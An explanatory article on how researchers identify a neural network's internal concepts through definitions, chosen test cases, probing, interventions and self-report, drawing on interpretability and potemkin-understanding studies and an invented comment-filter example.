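# Identifying an AI System's Internal Concepts by Description, Cases, Probing and Self-Report

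## What an internal concept is and what counts as identifying one

A neural network turns an input into an output through many stages of arithmetic, using numbers that come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Training leaves the network treating some inputs alike and others differently. An internal concept is a distinction of this kind that the network makes during its computation, whether or not anybody has a word for it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, try to find these distinctions and put them into words. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, instead use "concept" for the human-readable description of a pattern that a model has learned. Keeping the distinction separate from its description is useful because the description can be wrong.

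An identification of a network's concept can be wrong even when the network's answers look right. An image classifier may label photographs of wolves correctly because it responds to the snow behind them. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite this case to argue that a machine and a person can share a word without sharing a concept. They connect it to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's thought experiment in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and the speaker's behavior fits all of them. Unlike the linguist, who can observe only behavior, someone who studies a network can also read every number inside it.

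### Layers, activations and directions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) outlines how the model processes them. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a long series of computations called layers. Within each layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network transforms each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

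An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a sentence produces the activation (2, 1, −1), and that somebody suspects the weights (0.6, 0, −0.8) of picking out a property of sentences. Multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results gives what mathematicians call a dot product:

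(2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0) + (−1 × −0.8) = 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0

A different sentence, with the activation (1, 3, 1), gives 0.6 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.2. A fixed list of weights like this is called a direction because its three numbers define a direction in three-dimensional space, and the weighted sum measures how far an activation extends that way. If the sum is high for sentences that have the property and low for the others, the direction is a candidate for how the network represents that property. A neuron is a single entry of the activation, so it corresponds to the direction with a weight of 1 for that entry and 0 for the rest.

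Researchers call a neuron or a direction a "feature" when they treat it as a possible unit of what the network represents. The word has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) decided against defining features as properties that people can understand, because a network that predicts protein folding might learn a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they acknowledged is slightly circular.

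### Superposition, and why researchers look for directions

Few neurons in language models stand for just one thing. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions, so the features have to overlap.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number *h*, equal to the first minus the second. When *h* is 1, only the first feature is present, and when *h* is −1, only the second is. When *h* is 0, either both are absent or both are present, and no decoder can tell which from *h* alone. If each feature is present independently with probability *p*, both are present with probability *p*², which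 for *p* = 0.05 is one input in 400. At that value of *p*, a decoder that sets negative values to zero accounts for a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variation, or about 95%. A plain weighted sum never accounts for more than 50%, however rare the features are.

Two numbers can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. A feature present alone at strength *t* reads as *t* along its own direction and −*t*/2 along the other two, so discarding negative readings recovers it exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the activation is the same as for an empty input. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of problem, with five features and two numbers. The network kept only the two most important features when features were often present together, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent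 90% of the time. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

As a result, a reading along one direction also picks up faint traces of other features, and a feature may be present even if a weighted sum gives a poor reading of it. Shi and colleagues add that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two perpendicular features are each rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap.

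One reason to expect features to lie along directions is that, as Elhage and colleagues point out, most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums. A neuron in the next layer can therefore pick up a feature in one step if it lies along a direction, and would need more steps otherwise. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, also provided early evidence. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". Such arithmetic doesn't always work, however. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

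The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, has clear counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, the design behind most language models, but accepts that directions can approximate some human-interpretable features. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to disprove, because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs.

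Whether a probe finds a concept can depend on which feature it is trained to detect. Lee and colleagues recount experiments on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes (classifiers that read a property from activations by weighted sums) distinguished white discs from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers trained probes to distinguish "my" discs from "your" discs, accuracy rose to 99%. The activations encoded the board in these terms rather than by colour.

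### Three senses of "the model's concept"

Suppose a website uses a language model to flag insulting comments, and its owner wants to know whether the model has the concept of an insult or only that of swearing. An insult here is a remark that belittles its target, and swearing is the use of taboo words. In this invented example, the site has 1,000 comments, of which 450 insult someone with a swear word and 450 do neither. Another 60 are polite insults ("How brave of you to publish this before learning the subject"), and 40 are friendly swearing ("That was bloody brilliant, thank you"). A filter that flags every comment with a swear word, and no others, agrees with a careful human reader on 900 comments and misclassifies the other 100.

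"The model's concept of an insult" can mean how the model sorts cases. The evidence is then the comments it flags, and the goal is to find the concept's extension, the set of all cases to which it applies. The phrase can also mean any information in the activations at some layer that separates insults from other remarks. Or it can mean the definition the model writes when a user asks what an insult is.

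A model's definition of a concept, the cases it applies the concept to, and the information in its activations can disagree. For example, a model might correctly define an insult as "a remark meant to demean someone" but flag only swearing, even though a probe can read from its activations both whether a remark is meant to demean and whether it contains swearing. The claim that this model "knows what an insult is" would be true in one sense and false in another. Anyone who claims to have identified a concept therefore needs to say which sense they mean, and to give an argument if they use evidence for one sense to support another.

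### Four tests of an identification

Suppose a researcher proposes a particular direction as the model's concept of an insult. Four tests are relevant to the proposal: extension, information, use and misfiring. The last three follow Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which took them from the philosophy of cognitive science and turned them into experiments. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

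**Extension.** The description has to cover the cases that the network groups together, which may differ from those a person would group together. If the direction responds to friendly swearing but not to polite insults, "swearing" is the right description and "insult" is the wrong one. Agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence for a description, because any finite set of cases fits more than one rule. Herrmann and Levinstein raise the same problem for truth, since "true" and "true and believed by most Westerners" apply to the same statements on any list of settled facts.

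**Information.** Activations must carry information about the property. The standard measure is mutual information, which Harding writes as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where Z is the property, h the activation, and H the uncertainty in bits. If half of all comments are insults, a reader who knows nothing else faces one bit of uncertainty. If seeing the activation always makes the reader 90% sure one way or the other, and rightly so, 0.47 bits remain and the activation carries 0.53. Harding's practical test is to train a probe and check it on inputs that it has not seen, since a successful probe puts a floor under this quantity.

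If activations carry information about a property, that alone is weak evidence that the network represents it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Similarly, whatever makes a comment insulting was in the text before the network processed it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the example of a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink in stock at the printing works. The map represents the streets and not the ink because drivers use its information about the streets to navigate.

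The network must **use** the information. Harding's experiment lowers the information that an activation carries about one property, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse in the way that losing this information predicts. For example, a model that continues "The man with the children" may give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Erasing the information about singular and plural should push both towards 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit has changed the tense but not the model's grasp of number. For the invented filter, erasing the insult direction should make it worse at telling polite insults from compliments, but not at telling questions from statements. A common variant is steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs and observe what changes.

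Changing one property while leaving everything else as it was is an ideal, because one activation carries many properties at once. An edit aimed at one can damage another, and the experimenter can check only some of the others. Lee and colleagues see the difference between containing information and using it as a persistent source of confusion in the literature, where authors often treat evidence that a representation has formed as evidence that later layers depend on it.

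A representation should be capable of being wrong. In a hypothetical example from Harding, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can test this explanation by changing the activation so that it marks a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. An activation with no information about nouns and verbs would not have misrepresented anything.

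Whether a case is a misfire or part of the concept's extension depends on how the concept is described. Suppose the proposed direction in the website's filter gives a high reading on "That was bloody brilliant". This is a misfire if the concept is described as "insult", but correct if it is described as "swearing". A researcher who can call any awkward case a misfire can defend any description, so the classification needs other evidence, such as whether correcting the supposed error improves the model's performance on its task.

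Yetman drops this fourth test, arguing that right and wrong representations do not by themselves explain success and failure. A map that is accurate only about highways serves a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map would. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, whereas a map of Toronto helps to explain trips between any two points in the city. Both objections carry weight against a general theory of representation. But the test is still useful for the narrower task of identifying a concept, because a description that no case could contradict would only list the inputs to which the direction happened to respond.

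Herrmann and Levinstein propose a separate standard for beliefs and compare it with Harding's. Their accuracy and use criteria correspond to Harding's information and use criteria. They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant, since anything that marks sentences as true can also mark false ones. They add coherence (a model that rates "Paris is in France" as true should rate its denial as false) and uniformity (the same method of reading truth from the model should work for statements about cities and about arithmetic). They write that these two additions have no counterpart for linguistic properties in general. Use is also harder to establish for beliefs. If researchers change "People" from plural to singular inside the model, the next word should shift from "are" to "is". If they reverse its marking of a fact, the expected change depends on what the model is doing, because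 it could use true beliefs to lie as well as to speak honestly.

### Why nobody can look up the answer

In a toy network, the feature directions are explicit parameters that anyone can inspect after training. Shi and colleagues note that the features are usually unknown in a network trained on ordinary text. Researchers estimate them, then judge the estimates indirectly, by how well a verbal description predicts when a feature is active or by how an edit changes the output. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims on a scale of six levels. The lowest level requires that some decoder read the property from the activation better than a guess made without it. The highest requires that an account of the network's features predict the results of interventions that were not used to build the account.

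Researchers can inspect every activation and weight in a model, but Harding observes that even a complete account of the arithmetic reveals very little about how the system handles properties such as "noun" or "insult". Nobody knows how the later layers decode what the earlier ones supply. A probe is a stand-in for that unknown decoder, so Harding wants an intervention to hold up against every plausible probe, which in practice means testing it against a sample of several. Kaarel Hänni goes further in a post on searching for concepts by the relations they must satisfy, arguing that even a complete list of a model's features would leave open which of them, if any, detects dog snouts. Some features may match no human word. Researchers know the right answer beforehand mainly when the concept is planted, meaning that they have deliberately trained a piece of knowledge or a habit into a test model.

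When there are no known correct answers to check against, much depends on the kind of evidence a method can produce. Feldhus and Kopf point out that probes can find only concepts that somebody thought to name. This limit led researchers to methods that produce free-form descriptions. Some methods attach short verbal descriptions, called labels, to features. Others use activation verbalizers, which are language models trained to describe activations in ordinary language.

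| Route | Access it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a definition | Text in, text out | A rule in words |
| Present chosen cases | Text in, text out | Verdicts that trace part of the extension |
| Train a probe | Activations, plus examples labeled for a named concept | A classifier, often a direction, and its accuracy |
| Erase or steer | The power to change activations during a run | A change in the output, or none |
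| Learn features without naming them, then label them | Activations from a large body of text, plus a person or model to write the labels | A catalog of features with short descriptions |
| Ask for a self-report, the model's account of its own internal state | Text in, text out; activations too, for checking the report | A statement in the model's own words |
| Train an activation verbalizer | Activations, plus a second model to train | Descriptions of an activation, or answers to questions about it |

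## Asking the model for a definition and checking that it follows it

The simplest way to find out what a model means by a word is to ask it for a definition. We can then check whether the model follows it. If a model defines an insult as a remark meant to belittle its target, it should flag polite insults but not friendly swearing.

### The procedure

An investigator asks the model to define the concept and then sets it tasks that call for the concept. Each task goes into a fresh context, meaning a new conversation in which the model cannot see its definition or its earlier answers. The usual tasks are:

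- Classification: the model decides whether a given example falls under the concept.
- Generation: the model writes a new example, often under side conditions that keep it from repeating a stock one.
- Editing: the model changes an example so that it starts or stops falling under the concept.

The investigator works out what the definition implies for each case and counts the answers that depart from it.

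A wrong definition that the model follows is more useful for identifying its concept than a correct one that it ignores. For example, someone may believe that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables. This is wrong (the pattern is five, seven, five), but the belief can be used to predict which poems that person will write and accept as haiku.

Language models may grade the definitions poorly. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) concludes that models can detect when a term appears in the wrong context, but do not reliably judge a definition when the context is right. They had trouble identifying incomplete definitions and rejected some correct ones.

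### Why a definition is good evidence about people

Teachers accept a good definition as a sign that a student has understood, even though it is one answer out of the countless answers a student might give. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out what makes this reasonable. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

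f: X → {0, 1}

that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. People hold only some of the conceivable interpretations, and F_h stands for the set of those. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on S agrees with it everywhere.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and some think the lines must rhyme. Either mistake would show up in a definition, so a single request for a definition is a keystone, and anyone who answers it correctly can be trusted to answer every other question about haikus correctly.

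The inference depends on F_h. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, it may answer the keystone correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built. Their definition requires only one wrong answer elsewhere, which almost any system would give, so the interesting quantity is how often a system answers wrongly.

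### Seven models and 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, to define 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct. They then counted how often each model failed on the other tasks, using only the concepts it had defined correctly. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing.

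The researchers doubled the first of these figures, the classification error rate. Guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so doubling makes guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. The other two rates are not doubled, so in plain percentages the models did better at classification than at generation or editing, although the table of results gives the opposite impression.

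The figures also mix several kinds of failure. In classification, the models got between 9% and 27% of the game theory cases wrong, and between 31% and 41% of the psychological bias cases. Game theory concepts have exact definitions, but the "right" answer for a bias was the majority opinion of three psychologists about a Reddit post, so some of those errors may be cases on which reasonable judges differ. Generation tasks had side conditions, such as requiring every number in a game's payoff table to be different, and a model can break one while getting the concept right. Two models failed every game theory generation task, but each gave at most nine answers.

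A correct definition alone may be too weak a test, since a teacher would also want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter test that required a correct definition and several correct classifications, but performance on ten further questions was only modestly better. The choice of cases may matter more than their number.

### Testing a model against itself

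A model that defines a concept correctly but misapplies it might be consistently following a different rule, or it might have no stable rule. To separate these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept, 2,880 items in all. In a new conversation, they showed each model an item it had produced and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, because any mismatch between what the model produced and how it later judged it counts against the model.

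These scores are also doubled, so the average of 0.22 means that models contradicted their own labels about 11% of the time. The rate varied widely, from about 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted its own labels only 2% of the time, yet misclassified about 24% of the examples that people had supplied. We would expect this pattern if the model had a steady concept that differed from the intended one, or if it wrote easy examples for itself. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

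A second automatic test started from exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them, and then graded its answers in a separate query. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked how two people are related if the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", but then marked the answer wrong. Across models, about 31% of these grades differed from the grade expected under the procedure.

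The formal framework assigns each model a single function f, but no single f describes a model that contradicts itself, such as by writing a line to illustrate slant rhyme and then denying that it is one. There is then no single answer to which cases the model's concept covers. The best available description has to state separately what the model counts as a slant rhyme when sorting and what it produces as one when writing.

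### Definitions that a computer can run

A definition in English leaves room for argument about what it implies. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, removed most of that room by asking for a program. Their material was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a hidden transformation. The solver normally has to apply the transformation to one new grid. In *PotARCin* the model also has to:

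- write a Python program that carries out the transformation (this is the definition);
- decide which of five further pairs obey the rule;
- invent a new pair that obeys it;
- repair a corrupted pair;
- work backwards from an output grid to an input that would produce it.

The researchers have their own program for every rule, so a computer does all the grading.

Beger and colleagues tested five newer models on 400 public puzzles, twice each. The models solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way but passed all five tests on only 21–58%. Part of that drop is expected because five tests give a model five chances to fail. A better comparison is to check, when the model wrote a correct program, whether its other answers agree with that program. Right answers agreed with it 99.1% of the time, but wrong answers agreed only 21.1% of the time. Beger and colleagues take the 21.1% figure as direct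 evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly.

The second figure is less informative than it seems. If a program gives the right verdict on a pair of grids and the model gives the wrong one, the two must differ. The agreement rate is above zero only because a program counted as "correct" if it passed the handful of examples in the puzzle. Such a program can still be wrong about other grids, sometimes in the same way as the model's answer.

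The error rate that matters counts every wrong answer from a model with a correct program. From the study's counts, this rate is about 7% for individual classifications, 16% for invented pairs and 10% for backward inferences. Without the wrong answers that were consistent with the program, the rates are roughly 7%, 10% and 5%. Error rates were higher on 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand, but those rates are based on far fewer answers.

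| Share of wrong answers after a correct definition | Mancoridis and colleagues | *PotARCin*, public puzzles | *PotARCin*, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 27% | 7% | 19% |
| Generate an example | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| Edit an example | 40% | not in this analysis | not in this analysis |
| Infer an input from an output | not tested | 10% | 30% |

The columns differ in models, concepts and grading, so the differences between their results do not measure progress. Scores on the public puzzles overstate the models' ability because some of the models have trained on them. The new puzzles are probably a better guide to how a model handles a rule it has just worked out.

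The same model may pass a test and fail a repeat of it, which affects how to read all of these numbers. In another of the study's experiments, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and ran ten more rounds. Trying five different tests once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single test five times did so in 20.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but it nearly vanishes (15.0% against 14.4%) when the invented pairs are left out. So a good part of the apparent gap between defining a concept and using it is ordinary unreliability on each test. An investigator should repeat every test several times before concluding that a model has one rule for definitions and another for cases.

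The model should also do the same amount of reasoning before it answers in each task. When the team ran Claude Opus 4.6 without a reasoning budget, its share of correct programs fell from 67% to 48% and its share of correct repairs from 88% to 66%. If a model writes a definition after long reasoning but makes a classification immediately, the two may differ for that reason alone.

### Stated rules beside the answers they explain

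A model's definition can show that it reached right answers using a wrong concept, which is the reverse of the potemkin problem. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". They asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to produce each output grid and state the rule in words. They then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations without capturing that idea, and those that were wrong.

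One puzzle called for removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each color, and delete the first two. This rule happened to fit every demonstration.

When the grids were given as text, about 27% of o3's correct answers rested on an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because roughly 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify (excluding them raises 7% to 9%), nobody collected rules for their wrong answers, and people saw the grids as pictures while the models received digits. Even so, a score based on the grids alone would have put o3 slightly ahead of people, at 76% against 73%, and hidden the difference in the rules they used.

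In text, between 92% and 98% of the models' grids followed from the rule stated with them, whether or not that rule was the intended one. This is much better agreement than one might expect from the potemkin results, probably because each model gave the rule and the grid in one answer, where one could shape the other. Agreement within one answer is weaker evidence than agreement across fresh contexts.

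Beger and colleagues also ran 48 of the test cases three times. The model's rule was in the same category all three times in only about 55% of these cases. A model's definitions of familiar words such as "insult" may vary less than rules it has just inferred from a puzzle, but asking for a definition only once can't show whether the model would give the same one again.

The pattern reversed when the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of text. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for 5.8%. It had often misread the picture, for example by getting the size of the grid wrong. A model can state the intended rule and still give a wrong answer because it misreads the case or cannot write out the result.

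### Do people follow their own definitions?

The keystone argument depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept can use it. Mancoridis and colleagues supported this with selected examples of errors that people would not make, but they did not give the same tasks to a group of people. The assumption is plausible for haikus and dominated strategies, but there is some evidence against it for less exact concepts.

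*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compares eight models with people on 15 emotions. Participants imagined everyday situations in which they felt a named emotion, and rated each situation on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it demanded. Separately, they rated how strongly each scale distinguishes one emotion from another, such as happiness from pride. In the first task they showed implicitly what separates two emotions, and in the second they stated it explicitly.

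For each scale the researchers measured the implicit separation of emotions A and B as

|δ| = |Pr(rating for A > rating for B) − Pr(rating for A < rating for B)|

If the effort rating for pride is higher than the one for happiness in three-quarters of comparisons and lower in the rest, |δ| is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. For each of 90 pairs of emotions, the researchers then ranked the 17 scales by |δ| and by the explicit ratings, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the stated order matched the actual one exactly.

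The models averaged between 0.24 and 0.55, while people averaged 0.06, which was not distinguishable from zero in the study. By this measure, the models followed their own account of the concepts better than people followed theirs.

The human figure is noisy because it comes from only 41 participants, with about five explicit ratings for each pair of emotions. When the researchers added matching noise to the models' ratings of situations, but not to their explicit rankings, 84–101% of the gap remained. They don't name a cause for the low human score, though they mention poor introspection about emotional judgments as one possibility. Ranking the scales that separate two emotions is also a harder and stranger task than defining a word.

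Still, the result casts doubt on the premise for concepts like "insult", which is closer to "guilt" than to "haiku" in that people recognize cases easily, disagree about borderline ones, and may explain their own judgments poorly. For such a concept, a mismatch between a model's definition and its judgments alone doesn't show that the model differs from people. Showing that would require comparing the model with people who have done the same tasks.

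### What a definition shows about the inside of the model

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then tried to complete a poem by rhyming "out" with "soft", then correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme. On the potemkin reading, the explanation was a façade. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, reply that something must lie behind the explanation, since the model could both explain the scheme and spot the error. They argue that language models contain many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, and that explaining a concept may depend on different mechanisms than applying it does. Behavior alone does not show whether a wrong application occurred because the right mechanism is missing, is inactive, is working from a garbled version of the case, or is outweighed by others.

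Their case for the last possibility includes an experiment on models that were failing to match parentheses even though they had the competence to do it. When researchers strengthened the more reliable mechanisms inside these models, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%.

A model's failure to produce an answer can be just as misleading. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) examines words that a model cannot produce from their definitions but can recognize, and can produce after a small hint about their form. It also warns of the opposite error, since a definition may point to the answer so clearly that a model could pick the word from four options without ever having stored it.

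A model's correct definition does not show that the model uses it. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry, and add the tens. Interpretability researchers traced the computation and found that one pathway estimated the sum at about 92 while another computed its last digit, 5. Combining the two gave 95. Queloz and Beckmann observe that Claude's explanation describes a sound procedure, but not the one that produced the answer.

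A model's definition of a term is direct evidence of what it writes when asked for a meaning. If the model's verdicts in fresh contexts match the definition over many cases, the definition is also a good description of how the model sorts those cases. Even perfect agreement would not show whether the model uses one mechanism for both tasks or two that happen to give matching results. Asking the model to report what it is computing at a given moment is a different request, and the answer is harder to check.

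### The insult filter

In an invented example, the owner of the website with the comment filter asks the model ten times, in separate conversations, what an insult is. Every answer amounts to "a remark meant to belittle its target, with or without taboo words". The owner then submits forty comments, one at a time, and uses the same word, "insult", in the question about each.

| Comments, ten of each kind | Flags expected from the definition | Flags expected from "swearing" | Flags observed |
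|---|---|---|---|
| Insults with swear words | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Polite insults | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Friendly swearing | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's own definition correctly predicts 23 of the 40 comments, and "swearing" correctly predicts 37. On the doubled scale of Mancoridis and colleagues, the failure rate would be 0.85, which is close to guessing. That would describe the filter poorly, because it follows another rule, "swearing", quite consistently.

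Next the owner asks for ten insults. The model writes ten belittling remarks with no swear words, so it follows its definition when writing. When the owner shows it the same remarks in new conversations, it flags one. The owner now has to record that "insult" means a belittling remark when this model writes and something close to swearing when it sorts comments.

The owner then runs another easy test, pasting the model's definition into the question and submitting the forty comments again. This time the model flags nine of the ten polite insults and one of the ten friendly remarks. It can evidently apply the rule when the question includes it, and the owner has found a better prompt for the filter. The improvement does not show whether the model detected the belittling in the first run and disregarded it, or missed it.

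Before attributing the remaining errors to the model, the owner should ask a few people for a definition and then have them judge the same forty comments. If careful readers disagree about one of the polite insults, the model's verdict on that comment is not evidence about its concept.

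## Choosing cases that tell rival concepts apart

In the invented example, the filter's verdicts on forty comments fitted "swearing" far better than "insult". If all forty comments were under 500 words, the verdicts fitted "swearing, in comments of under 500 words" just as well. Testing a model on cases can eliminate a rival rule like this only after someone has thought of it.

### Why verdicts never single out one rule

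The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) to show that the same cases can fit two different concepts. An object is grue if somebody examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds dug up after the date. Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both addition and "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asking for 68 + 57 separates the two rules, because addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. If the person answers 125, their answers still fit a variant of quus with a cutoff of 1,000.

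Quine's "gavagai" example raises the same problem for anyone learning a word. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would you still call this Dax?* that children cope because they share certain habits. For example, children and adults are more willing to extend a new name to an object that differs in color or texture than to one that differs in shape. A network may not share these habits.

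### What a run of agreements rules out

Suppose the model and a candidate rule give different verdicts on a share *e* of all comments. A comment drawn at random shows no difference with probability 1 − *e*, and *n* independent comments all show none with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

For *e* = 0.05 and *n* = 59, this is 0.048. If the true difference were 5% or more, 59 agreements in a row would therefore happen less than one time in twenty, so such a run excludes a 5% difference at 95% confidence. Excluding a 1% difference takes 299 agreements. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by *e*. If there is a single disagreement, excluding a 5% difference takes 93 comments instead of 59.

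The result holds only for the population the comments came from. If the owner samples a gardening site, the filter may pass there and still fail on a gaming forum where friends swear at each other. Kripke's example is an extreme case, because even a million random sums of numbers below 57 could not distinguish addition from quus. Asking about the same comment many times measures how consistent the model's answer is, but it still counts as one case.

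### Cases on which the rivals disagree

Random sampling is an expensive way to compare two particular rules, because they agree on most ordinary cases. The invented site's 1,000 comments fall into four groups:

| | Swear word | No swear word |
|---|---|---|
| **Belittles its target** | 450 comments; both rules flag them | 60 comments; only "insult" flags them |
| **Does not belittle** | 40 comments; only "swearing" flags them | 450 comments; neither rule flags them |

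Only the 60 polite insults and the 40 friendly comments with swear words can separate "insult" from "swearing". A random sample of ten comments misses both groups 35% of the time, and it takes 29 comments to bring that risk below 5%.

An owner who picks comments from these two groups needs far fewer. Suppose the filter follows one of the two rules but departs from it on 10% of comments. Each verdict on a polite insult or a friendly comment with swearing is then nine times as probable under one rule as under the other. Three verdicts that all match the "swearing" rule favor it by 9³, or 729, to 1. Verdicts on the other 900 comments do not change the odds.

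Comments chosen this way may share some other property. Friendly swearing is often excited, so a filter that flagged strong feeling would flag "That was bloody brilliant" and miss a cool, polite insult, just as a filter that flagged swear words would. To tell the two filters apart, the owner needs calm swearing ("It's the bloody green one on the left") and excited praise without swear words. Each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of groups of comments, so ten properties make 1,024. Nobody can fill every group for every conceivable property, so the owner has to judge which rivals are worth testing.

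### Pictures with conflicting cues

The best-known use of this method tests how networks recognize objects. A photograph of a cat has a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network relied on. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used only source images that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, and their instructions didn't mention shape or texture.

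When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For the convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual design for image classifiers, the figure ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. One of them, ResNet-50, rose from 22% to 81% after the researchers trained it on pictures whose textures came from random paintings, so the network's design did not make a low score inevitable. Adding language to the training of image classifiers also shifts them towards shape, according to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026).

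Later work has weakened the conclusion that these networks rely on texture. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that every model tested became more shape-biased as the background texture became less prominent. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

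Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. When they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, the network kept 83%. With a six-by-six grid, which breaks up larger parts, it kept only 28%, whereas people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts.

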